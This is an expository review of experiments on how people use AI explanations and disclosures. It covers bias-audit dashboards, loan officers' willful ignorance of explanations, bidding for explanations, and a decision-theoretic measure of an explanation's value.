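It is much easier to check where a face is than whether a review is deceptive. The task is more like the mazes, where people could see that a highlighted path went through a wall. Every participant in these experiments corrected explanations, so the results can't show whether correcting them made people more discerning. Correcting may make people warier. According to Pesenti and colleagues, a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found that letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it and their impression of its accuracy.

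### A tool built for finding bias

The job-matching dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues tested on 70 human resources employees and job seekers did much of the detective work for its users. It showed how the system treated different groups, rather than explaining individual outputs. Its four measures covered:

- how often the system suggested vacancies to a group, compared with the average
- how often it did so compared with the most favoured group
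- whether it treated similar candidates alike
- whether changing a trait such as gender would change the result

The researchers generated 10,000 fictional candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which answers were correct. Participants chose a trait and named the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the trait ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four named the wrong group, while the others gave vague answers, named a measure or didn't know.

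People's scores on a test of how well they understood the measures did not predict whether they found the disadvantaged group, probably because the dashboard's home page displayed the three groups with the worst overall results. That display wouldn't help much with a harder task, such as deciding which measure matters most. The measures are also easy to confuse. In one passage, Verheyden and colleagues describe a high impact ratio (a group's suggestion rate divided by that of the most favoured group) as a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition a low ratio signals discrimination.

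People were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they felt they understood the dashboard had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That feeling was more closely related to their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51), but familiarity had little or no relationship with the test scores (0.20). One confident participant, asked to justify some test answers, replied "because it is very clear". Others doubted themselves but gave good answers. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

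The researchers also recorded clicks and hovering, but neither predicted how well people understood the dashboard or how well they thought they understood it. Verheyden and colleagues point out that someone may hover over a number out of curiosity or because they are lost. People who spent longer on the task were better at finding the disadvantaged group, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

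People did not reliably use the features they called helpful. One task was to find other traits that might have contributed to the bias, and the dashboard had a diagram of relationships between traits for this purpose. Only ten people used it for that task. Seven people named the diagram as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for that task.

As in the loan study, every participant examined a biased system, so the results can't show whether the dashboard helps people tell a biased system from a fair one.

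### When the tool has already flagged some faults

A tool that points people towards likely faults may also discourage them from looking elsewhere. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) asked 16 people who build machine-learning models to audit two fictional systems for rating employees. Software flagged 12 results for each system, such as an unusually low accuracy for one ethnic group. Participants marked the results they thought deserved further investigation.

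Everyone used two versions of the tool. One listed only the flagged results, and participants could click a group's name to see the rest. The other showed all the results and highlighted the flagged ones.

| Average number of results marked | Flagged results listed | Flagged results highlighted among all |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 8.19 | 7.31 |
| Not flagged | 0.56 | 2.25 |

When participants had the list, they marked far fewer of the results that the software hadn't flagged, even though the researchers had reminded them how to find these. The difference in how many flagged results they marked could be due to chance. Some participants had good reasons for marking unflagged results. One thought that wrongly rating employees as below standard would be especially harmful, and another noticed that the training data contained few people from the affected group.

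Marking more results isn't necessarily better, because the researchers had no independent record of which ones reflected real problems. They also compared two ways of presenting flags without testing a version that had none, so the experiment can't show whether flagging itself narrows people's attention. Still, it raises a concern about dashboards that put the worst-looking groups on the first page, as the job-matching dashboard did.

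### Describing the AI instead of its mistakes

Designers can also try to make people more careful by telling them something general about the AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request for leave. The 2024 language model GPT-4o suggested how to continue as they typed.

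Before writing, three of the four groups saw charts of the AI's supposed values, such as how important family, work and religion were to it. The researchers had made the charts by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey of values. The charts didn't identify a specific fault, unlike a warning about a hospital tag or the disclosure in the loan study. Most of the writing suggestions were unrelated to the values shown.

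The AI's share of the final text was 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw charts than in the group that didn't. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the three, where the AI supplied 23.8% of the text, against 36.4% without charts. Comparing the AI's values with the participant's own had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected it to work best.

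Even the significant result is less certain than it looks. The test treats 158 texts as independent, although 79 people wrote two each. The group without charts also answered questions about their own values before writing, while the group with significantly lower reliance answered them afterwards. People who answered the questions first and then saw only the AI's values are a cleaner comparison with the group without charts, and their reliance was not significantly lower.

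More familiar warnings, such as disclaimers, may have even less effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated how much disclaimers influenced their view of information from an AI. The average rating was 3.11 with a disclaimer in a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Some people took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said they had more confidence in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

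Gao and colleagues' charts described the AI in general, not how it had produced any particular suggestion, so their experiment did not test explanations. The suggestions also weren't right or wrong in the way a loan prediction is, so the experiment can't show whether people became more discerning. Those who used less of the AI's text may have rejected suggestions that suited them as well as ones that didn't.

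## Choosing not to see an explanation that may reveal bias

In the loan study by Goyal and colleagues, explanations appeared whether people wanted them or not. A loan officer at a bank may be able to read the AI's risk score without opening the explanation. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, gave people that choice in an experiment with real loans, then ran a second experiment on how much people would pay for an explanation (*Preference for Explainable AI*, 2026; earlier version circulated in December 2025).

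### Two borrowers and three offers

Chan (2025) recruited participants online to act as loan officers for a private lender in the United States, using a design registered in advance in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only one loan of $10,000, or override it and approve both. A random draw determined whose answers would take effect. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people and exclude anyone who failed a question about what their answers would decide.

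Pay varied at random. Some people earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper in an online research library.

Some participants always saw an explanation and some never did. The rest could choose, and Chan varied what he told them about it:

- no hint about the content
- a hint that the AI might use financial factors
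- a hint that the AI might use demographics

These offers varied little besides the stated purpose, because the decision stayed the same and people with the same kind of pay received different hints. But the demographic hint also raises the possibility that the AI is biased, which makes it a mild form of disclosure.

Chan also varied the borrowers' descriptions. Some participants learned that the two borrowers differed in race and gender. Others were given an arbitrary difference instead, with one borrower having an odd phone number and the other an even one.

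The explanations came in three versions. One vaguely described how a neural network predicts risk. Another added a SHAP feature attribution covering only the high-risk borrower's finances, and the third instead added one covering finances, race and gender.

### Who skipped the explanation

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, an account of the December 2025 version. These percentages alone don't show that people were avoiding anything, because a score takes a second to read and already shows which borrower the AI favours.

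People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than people with fixed pay to ask for the score, but less likely to ask for the explanation. When the offer drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than people with fixed pay to skip the explanation. This gap almost vanished when the arbitrary detail replaced race and gender. The 2026 version reports that the gap also shrank when the offer framed the explanation as purely financial.

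Altiorem gives the gap as 8.8 points, or 19.5%, without limiting it to one kind of offer. Taken literally, these figures imply that about 45% of people with fixed pay skipped the explanation, compared with 54% of people paid for repayment. But if 8.8 points were the average over three equally common offers, and the gap was 10 points with the demographic hint, the gaps for the other two would average about 8 points, so the gap would hardly fade without the hint. The 8.8-point and 10-point figures may cover different groups or come from different versions of the paper.

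It is also harder to show that a gap faded than to show that it exists. An even split of Chan's planned sample would give 250 people for each combination of pay and offer. With groups of that size, a 10-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance would rarely produce it. But the difference between two such gaps has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so even a fall from 10 points to zero would have a p-value of about 0.11. The real groups may have been larger, but the difference in the gap between offers would still be less certain than the gap itself.

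### Moral wiggle room

Chan considers the results consistent with willful ignorance, a form of information avoidance. Information avoidance means declining free information because of what it might oblige one to face. Economists usually study it with a game that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One person chooses between options A and B, which pay both that person and a stranger. The payments follow one of two versions:

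| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

The chooser always earns $1 more from A. In one version A costs the stranger $4, and in the other it is better for both of them. The chooser doesn't know which version applies but can find out for free by clicking a button, so someone who wants to be fair should click. In the original experiment, 44% chose without clicking.

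People also behave more selfishly when they can stay ignorant. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran the game again with smaller payments. When interests conflicted and people knew it, about a third chose A, the selfish option. In their first study, that share rose by 23 percentage points when people could choose without finding out whether interests conflicted. Uncertainty gives people "moral wiggle room", which lets them act in their own interest without clearly being unfair.

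In the loan experiment, approving only the low-risk borrower is like choosing A in the game, because it protects the bonus. The explanation might reveal that the high-risk borrower's rating partly reflects race or gender, which would make it harder to accept the AI's recommendation with a clear conscience. The analogy isn't exact, because the hidden information in the game is about how much the stranger will lose, while the high-risk borrower loses the same $10,000 loan whatever the explanation contains. The only thing the participant avoids learning is whether the refusal is fair.

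Participants had something to avoid, since Chan found that people were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies that the override rate rose from about 18% to 26%. Participants could easily correct the bias by approving both borrowers, which may be one reason the result differs from that of Goyal and colleagues' study, where women's approval rates fell.

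People might have overridden the AI because they thought a model using race and gender would be inaccurate, rather than because they thought it unfair. Chan asked participants to estimate how well the borrowers would repay and offered a reward for accuracy. Altiorem reports that controlling for these estimates didn't change the result.

### How much ignorance is deliberate?

The original finding has held up well. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies that used the game, all from the meta-analysis *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023). Of 3,332 people, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant, although the share ranged from 16% to 73% across studies.

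Not everyone who chose without looking was protecting their conscience. Exley and Kessler tested this with a control condition in which the chooser's payment went to another participant. Choosing A could no longer be selfish, so nobody needed ignorance as an excuse. In the first study, 54% still chose without looking, compared with 67% when their own money was at stake, a relative drop of only 19%. Across six studies, concern about looking selfish, to oneself or to others, explained between 14% and 34% of the ignorance.

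Exley and Kessler attribute some of the rest to inattention, confusion or laziness. In the usual version of the game, people can pick A or B immediately without thinking about the button. When people had to say whether they wanted the information before picking, the share who went without it fell from 65% to 21%. A smaller part seemed to come from reluctance to choose between two people or to learn bad news. In versions of the control condition that removed both problems, the share who went without the information fell from 54% to 44%.

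Chan's main outcome was a yes-or-no decision about seeing the explanation, so participants probably couldn't skip it by accident. More than half still skipped it, perhaps because a feature attribution takes more work to read than a pair of payments.

But people in both pay groups were reluctant to read, so effort alone can't explain why those paid for repayment skipped the explanation more often, especially since bonuses can increase engagement, as they seemed to in the maze experiments. The random assignment of pay therefore works much like Exley and Kessler's control condition. It also suggests that deliberate avoidance accounts for a minority of the skipping. If 54% of people paid for repayment skipped the explanation and 45% would have done so with fixed pay, the bonus explains about a sixth of their skipping, which is near the bottom of Exley and Kessler's range.

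### Avoiding the explanation or having no use for it

People whose pay depended on repayment may also have thought that an explanation of how the AI had used race or gender wouldn't earn them anything, since the score already showed which borrower was more likely to repay. People with fixed pay had no financial reason to prefer either borrower, so they were freer to think about fairness, which an explanation would help them judge.

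This account also predicts that the gap will shrink under the financial framing. An explanation of a borrower's finances might help someone judge whether the AI is right about repayment, so people in both pay groups have a use for it. An explanation that may involve demographics is more useful to someone thinking about fairness. The gap would then be larger with the demographic hint even if nobody was protecting their conscience. Replacing race and gender with phone numbers would shrink the gap because the explanation would no longer have much to do with fairness.

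Exley and Kessler's method could help separate willful ignorance from irrelevance. Researchers could tell some participants that the repayment bonus would go to another participant. They would still have a reason to want the loan repaid, but no selfish choice to excuse. If they skipped the explanation less often than people who kept the bonus themselves, that would support willful ignorance, while an equal rate would favor irrelevance.

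Another uncertainty is which group the demographic hint affected. A gap of 10 points can arise because the hint put off people paid for repayment or because it attracted people with fixed pay. These invented figures show the share of people who choose to see the explanation:

| | Financial hint | Demographic hint puts people off | Demographic hint attracts people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 45% | 45% | 55% |
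| Paid for repayment | 45% | 35% | 45% |

The gap under the demographic hint is 10 points in both cases, but people avoid an explanation because of the hint only in the first. In the second, the hint makes the explanation more popular overall. A bank deciding how to describe its explanations would need to know which case is closer to the truth. The offer without a hint is the natural baseline for telling them apart.

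In either case, loan officers who earn more when loans are repaid may be the least likely to read an explanation if their bank tells them it can reveal gender bias, even though the explanation is supposed to improve their decisions.

### The wording of an offer

Linh Vu, who led the 2023 meta-analysis, suggests that moralistic framing can encourage willful ignorance because it threatens people's self-image. Vu presents this as an idea for future research to test more systematically. Chan's demographic hint is not a good test of this idea because telling people that an AI might use demographics gives them no moral instruction. A researcher could compare Chan's hint with one stating that the explanation "can help you avoid discrimination" and a neutral one stating that it "shows how each input affected the prediction".

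Research with the wiggle-room game gives little basis for predicting the result. Grossman and Hua found that some studies reduced ignorance by making responsibility or consequences more salient, but that labelling a choice as corrupt and appealing to people's empathy had no effect. In pilot studies, researchers have also found that small changes to the question's wording can have outsized effects on how many people look. Researchers should therefore repeat Chan's comparison of hints with several wordings before relying on the size of the difference.

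Whether information is shown by default seems to matter more consistently. Grossman and Hua describe a 2014 experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. When an explanation appears automatically, people can't avoid learning that it exists, but they can still ignore it, as many did in the student drop-out study.

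### Blame for not looking

Ignorance might also protect people from others' disapproval. In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*, Chan argues that people may prefer opaque systems "because opacity can protect them from scrutiny or responsibility." He tested this by letting participants punish people who had made a "selfish" decision. Each cent a participant gave up reduced the other person's bonus by a dollar, up to $10. Participants chose how much to punish someone who knew that the AI took race into account, someone who didn't know, and someone who could have found out but chose not to.

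According to Altiorem, participants penalized people who were paid for repayment and accepted biased recommendations by 13.3% of their earnings. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the rating. Whether avoiding this information reduced the penalty depends on the comparison group for the 51% figure. If that group had no chance to find out, people who declined to look may still have been penalized less than those who looked and accepted the recommendation anyway. If the group knew, declining to look led to a larger penalty.

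Exley and Kessler cite evidence from earlier studies that people judge selfish acts less harshly when the person avoided information than when the person had all of it. Observers may be less forgiving when the information concerns racial or gender bias, but Chan's experiments also differ from the earlier ones in other ways. Chan's participants judged a described situation, and a manager or court might take a different view of a real loan officer who never opened the explanations.

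A $1 bonus is also small compared with a real commission, and these participants had no career or legal record to protect. Loan officers at a bank might avoid explanations more often because they have more money at stake. Fear of legal trouble could give them a reason not to know about the bias even if they earned nothing from the loans. But a bank can record who opens an explanation and ask why someone didn't, which could reduce avoidance.

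### Paying for an explanation

People can also turn down an explanation because they don't foresee how it would help. Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit and measured what an explanation was worth to people who only wanted to predict accurately.

Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, registered a plan to recruit 1,000 people. Each participant guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and earned a bonus for a correct guess. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk. The participant could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

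The bidding used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. A participant bids the most they would pay, and a price is then drawn at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant pays that price and sees the explanation. The bid affects whether participants buy but not the price they pay, so they do best by bidding exactly what the explanation is worth to them.

Everyone bid first with no additional information. They then received a private note about a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. The AI had learned from records in which such gaps usually meant job loss, but this borrower had spent the time in an accredited training programme. Participants then bid again.

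An invented example shows how the note makes the explanation more useful. Suppose the main reason for the label is equally likely to be the employment gap or high debt. Without the note, there is a 30% chance that the borrower repaid, whichever the reason. With the note, a label based on the gap looks like a mistake, so the chance that the borrower repaid rises to 80%, while for a label based on debt it remains 30%.

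| | Best guess without the explanation | Chance of being right | Best guess with the explanation | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | Defaulted | 70% | Defaulted, whichever feature it names | 70% |
| Note | Repaid | 55% | Repaid if it names the gap, defaulted if it names debt | 75% |

Without the note, the explanation can't improve someone's guess, though it may satisfy their curiosity. With the note, the average chance of repayment is 55%, halfway between 80% and 30%, and the explanation shows which of the two applies. Seeing the explanation then raises the chance of a correct guess by 20 percentage points, so it would be worth 20 cents if the bonus were $1.

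Instead, people were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation after they received the note. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan gave a short tutorial that walked people through why the note matters if the explanation names the employment gap but not if it names something else.

Chan attributes the fall to a failure of contingent reasoning, the ability to work out in advance what one would do in each possible case. Participants who have just learned the innocent reason for the gap may feel that the question is settled. To see why the explanation has become more valuable, they have to imagine finding the gap in it, then imagine finding debt instead, and notice that their best guess would differ.

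### Order, curiosity and the tutorial

Every participant bid first without the note and then with it, so part of the fall in bids could have happened because people grew tired of the task or less curious about the borrower. Giving some participants the note from the start would show how much of the fall came from the order.

The order can't explain the tutorial's effect, because everyone followed the same order and Chan assigned the tutorial at random. If people who did and didn't get the tutorial started with similar bids, those who got it ended up bidding about two-thirds more (1.237 ÷ 0.744 = 1.66). But participants may have taken a tutorial about the usefulness of explanations as a sign that they were supposed to bid more.

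The registered design includes a way to check for this. Half of the participants would see any explanation they bought before making their guess, and the other half only after their guess was final. For the second group, the explanation could satisfy curiosity but couldn't help them earn a bonus, so even a perfect reasoner would have no financial reason to bid more after receiving the note. If the tutorial raised bids only in the first group, people had probably understood its logic. If it raised bids equally in both groups, the more likely cause would be greater curiosity or a wish to please the researcher.

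In the maze experiments, people did pay more for an explanation when it was more useful, but they could see how hard a maze was and how much a path would help them. In Chan's task, the benefit depended on combining a fact people already knew with one they hadn't seen yet. The effort-and-benefit account can still describe their choices if it counts the benefit they expect. The note apparently lowered that expected benefit while raising the actual one.

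A loan officer may often be in this position. She knows from an interview that an applicant has an employment gap because he left work to train. She sees a "high risk" label and concludes that she needs no explanation because she already knows about the gap. Yet she can learn whether the AI has misread the gap only from the explanation. A line beside the button, such as "Check whether the AI relied on something you know to be misleading", would give the explanation a specific purpose without a full tutorial. Chan's experiment suggests such a line might increase demand for explanations, but he tested a guided walk through two cases, and a single sentence may not be enough to get people to do the reasoning themselves.

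## How much an explanation can help with a given task

In the example of the two-year employment gap, a calculation showed the explanation's value without an experiment. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman turn this kind of calculation into a general method in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They ask how much the best possible use of the available information could improve a decision, how much of that improvement people already achieve, and how much an explanation adds in practice.

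### Three values

A decision task, in their sense, has four parts. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy:

- **Actions:** order the biopsy or don't.
- **States:** the disease is present or absent, and the doctor doesn't know which.
- **Utility:** a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing a biopsy scores 0.5 either way.
- **Prior:** how common the disease is before the doctor knows anything about this patient.

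The method compares real people with an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how often each sign accompanies the disease and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. If V is the information available,

R(V) = average over V of [highest expected utility of any action, given V]

R(none) is the score from choosing the best single action for everybody.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients. The X-rays of 40 look suspicious, and 32 of these patients have the disease. Of the other 60, only 6 have it. These invented figures show how four decision makers would score:

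| Who decides | Biopsies | Biopsies that find disease | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner who knows only the prior | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| Doctors with X-rays and an AI's prediction | 40 | 25 | 0.55 |
| The same doctors with an explanation added | 50 | 33 | 0.58 |
| Ideal reasoner with the X-rays | 40 | 32 | 0.62 |

Let X be everything the doctor can see about the patient, and H the doctors' decisions without an explanation. Then

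theoretical value = R(X) − R(none) = 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H) = 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07

behavioural value = people's score with the explanation − their score without it = 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03

R(H) is the score an ideal reasoner could get from seeing only the doctors' decisions. Here it equals the doctors' own score. It would be higher than their score if they were reliably wrong, because the reasoner would do the opposite of what they decided.

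The theoretical value depends on the task, not the explanation, so if it is tiny, no explanation is worth testing on that task. To compare explanations, Guo, Ustun and Hullman also calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do with each explanation alone.

Using real chest X-rays, Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated that explanations had a theoretical value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score achievable without looking at the patient. Similar past cases contained more useful information on their own than feature attributions did, but every kind of explanation contained far less than the X-rays.

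The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained almost nothing useful beyond the prior. But the researchers generated those decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports, not by asking doctors to decide, and they defined the disease by the results of two blood tests. Real doctors' decisions might leave much less room for improvement.

The ceiling R(X) is also hard to estimate. No two X-rays are identical, so a reasoner who memorised the data would know every answer. To prevent this, the researchers group similar images and check that the reasoner does about as well on cases held back from the calculation. People who see the full images could in principle beat a ceiling based on groups, so it is better to treat these ceilings as estimates than as strict limits.

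### Why an ideal reasoner doesn't need the chart

A program computes a chart like Dana's from her file and the model's prediction. Someone who has both, and knows how often applicants with such files repay late, can learn nothing more about her from the chart:

R(X, prediction, explanation) = R(X, prediction)

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this for any explanation computed this way. If the reasoner can see everything the model was given, even the prediction is redundant.

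An explanation can therefore help only people who would otherwise miss something. A loan officer who skims a long file gets only a rough idea of what it says, and may find the chart easier to read. Another officer may know the odds but choose carelessly under time pressure, and could use the chart to decide whether to follow the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about how the inputs or the predictions relate to repayment can't benefit in either way. To help them, the explanation would have to state the missing fact, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

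The proof assumes that the user can see everything the model used. In Chan's bidding task, people couldn't see which feature had led to the "high risk" label, so the explanation was worth money even to an ideal reasoner. An explanation that brings in a fact from an outside source could also help such a reasoner.

### Two old experiments measured again

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the method to two published experiments. In the first, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Working alone, they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

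In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right 84% of the time, close to people's accuracy without the AI.

| Reviews | Explanation added to the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Highlighting of the words that counted most | +10 (7 to 13) |
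| Hotels | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Hotels | Highlighting of random words | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Books | Four kinds of highlighting | 0 to +1 |
| Beers | Four kinds of highlighting | −2 to 0 |

According to the reanalysis, people had a lot to gain in the hotel task, because their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. In the sentiment task, explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Even highlighting chosen by a human expert made no difference. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted this before anyone ran the study.

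Random highlighting produced most of the gain in accuracy, even though it can't have told anyone which reviews were fake. Lai and Tan found that any highlighting made people follow the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is right 87% of the time. People followed it 78.7% of the time with real highlighting and 73.4% with random highlighting, so the content probably mattered somewhat. But with real highlighting, they were not significantly more likely to follow right predictions than wrong ones. The behavioural value measures how much an explanation changed the results, but not whether anyone understood it.

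The near-zero result for sentiment also combines opposite effects. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Unlike the hotel participants, their participants also saw the AI's confidence in every condition, learned after each review whether they had been right, and earned a bonus of $0.50 or $1 for beating 90% or 95% accuracy, which they couldn't do by accepting every prediction. Any of these differences could have left less for an explanation to add.

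Both reanalyses explain results that were already known. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a related method to predict a result in advance. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses, then to revise each guess after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts and another used only the four that people could interpret, but the two AIs were about equally accurate.

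With the six-fact AI, seeing the estimate alone cut people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a SHAP chart made no difference (5.88), but highlighting on the chart where the AI had information that people tended to lack raised the reduction to 6.94 points. With the four-fact AI, the reduction with the highlighted chart was only 5.31 points, less than that AI's average of 5.96 across all conditions.

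This is good evidence that an explanation works better when it points to something people don't already know. But the researchers designed the task so that participants would have this gap in their knowledge. A line on the screen also told participants that the highlights marked "human-complementary information", so they got the highlights and a statement of their purpose together. Testing the highlights without that line would show how much the statement mattered.

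### An audit with a stand-in for the auditor

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied their method to auditing a model. They trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless comments. An auditor saw a piece of text, one model's continuation of it, and descriptions of one to five features that a sparse autoencoder had found in that model's internal activity. The auditor had to decide whether the model was the one trained on toxic comments.

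The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the feature descriptions. No human took part, so the results are weak evidence of how much these descriptions would help a person.

| Number of features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, in points | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers estimated that three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could use, and that a fourth and fifth added almost none. The stand-in kept improving but still performed far worse than the ideal reasoner. The researchers conclude that it failed to use much of the available information and that training might help.

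The instructions may have contributed to both results. The stand-in was told it was a "model security analyst" only when it was given features, so its role changed along with its information. The role alone probably had little effect, since accuracy didn't improve with one or two features. With or without features, the stand-in was asked whether the model was toxic or harmful, but its answers were scored by what the model had been trained on. It wasn't told that the two models were equally likely to come up. A human auditor given those instructions might also have fallen short of the ceiling without misreading anything.

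The stand-in knew what kind of fault to look for, unlike some of the people who inspected faulty image models. The ideal-reasoner result may not apply here either, because people are now trying to learn about the model itself. Two models can continue a text in the same way but differ internally, so their internal features could give even an ideal reasoner new information.

### What a stated purpose can add

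Stating an explanation's purpose can help people use it better, but it can't increase the most the explanation could help with a task, just as no warning could reveal the hospital tag in images that didn't contain it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly defines a signal's value as what it could achieve if used optimally, and notes that people may get less from it because they misread it or give it the wrong weight. Better wording can only help by reducing those errors.

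The limit applies to a fixed task and fixed information, and new instructions can change either. If the bank asks for a bias check instead of a loan decision, the unknown state becomes how the model treats women, so the value of Dana's chart, including the bar for part-time work, must be recalculated.

Instructions can also contain facts that help on their own. Lai and Tan told some participants that the AI was right about 87% of the time. Participants who got this statement but no explanation were 74.6% accurate, compared with 61.9% for people who saw only the AI's predictions and 72.5% for people who saw the predictions with highlighting. The statement was at least about as useful as the highlighting, and much easier to read.

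But people don't always use such facts as an ideal reasoner would. When the researchers falsely said that the AI was right 50% of the time, people still followed it more than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. Adding "5 out of 10 times" gave people no new information but removed most of the effect, so the wording changed how they understood the number.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

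Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The highlighted maze paths allowed this, and a sentence from a trusted source can settle where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may call it terrible in the last line.

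One paper listed 29 results from earlier experiments and judged whether each explanation let people verify the AI's prediction. In all five cases where it did, people and the AI achieved synergy, meaning they did better together than either did alone. Of the other 24 cases, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three did, but synergy also occurred when people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, so the explanation may not have been responsible.

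The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the cases themselves, and their theory could have influenced how they judged borderline ones. The five successes also involved different tasks from most of the failures. A better test would vary how much an explanation helps people verify the AI's answer within a single task. Fok and Weld suggest asking people which of a maze's three exits is closest. They predict that showing the shortest path to the AI's chosen exit won't produce synergy, because people still have to find the shortest paths to the other two, but that showing the shortest paths to all three will.

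Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that this theory overlooks how explanations, predictions and inputs are related. An explanation can help someone judge how far to trust an answer, or lead them to use something they know themselves, even if it doesn't show whether the answer is right. Even a general statement that the model is unreliable could help in these ways. In their view, verifiability matches usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the state, such as whether the disease is present.

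The two sides are partly measuring different things. The hotel study is a failure by Fok and Weld's standard, because people's 72.5% accuracy is well below the AI's 87%, but a success by Guo, Ustun and Hullman's, because highlighting raised people's accuracy by 10 points. Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification, and say that a path covering 90% of the maze may be enough. They limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that unverifiable explanations may help with audits. The house-price experiment counts against a strong version of their theory, because the highlights improved people's estimates without letting them verify the price. But the published comparisons don't show whether people with the highlights beat the AI, the outcome that matters to Fok and Weld.

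In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' written reasoning helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Nineteen students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance with so few students. The students could apparently do most of the checking without the reasoning.

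Language models acting as judges seemed to benefit more. When they had to judge an answer immediately, the reasoning raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. But they also reached 85% without it when they could think first, so the reasoning mostly replaced work they could have done themselves.

Rewording the reasons or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence didn't make errors easier to detect. Outside information did, whether it came from alternative solutions to the same maths problem or from a fact-check. This fits both accounts, since the information helps people verify the answer and raises the ceiling. Further training made two model families much more accurate, by up to 56 points on one test, but their reasons hardly became more useful for spotting errors.

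*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tests explanations on people who know enough to understand them but not enough to verify the answer on their own. This is the best group to test if people who can check an answer don't need the explanation and people who can't follow the explanation gain nothing from it.

### What people must know before a choice counts as an error

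In Lai and Tan's study, people who saw only the AI's predictions scored 61.9%. They could have scored about 87% by accepting every prediction, but nobody had told them how accurate the AI was, so the lower score doesn't necessarily show poor judgement.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024; published at CHI 2025) argues that researchers can call a choice biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants must know which actions and outcomes are possible and how their answers will be scored. To estimate the odds in each case, they also need enough information about how common each outcome is and how the AI's output relates to it.

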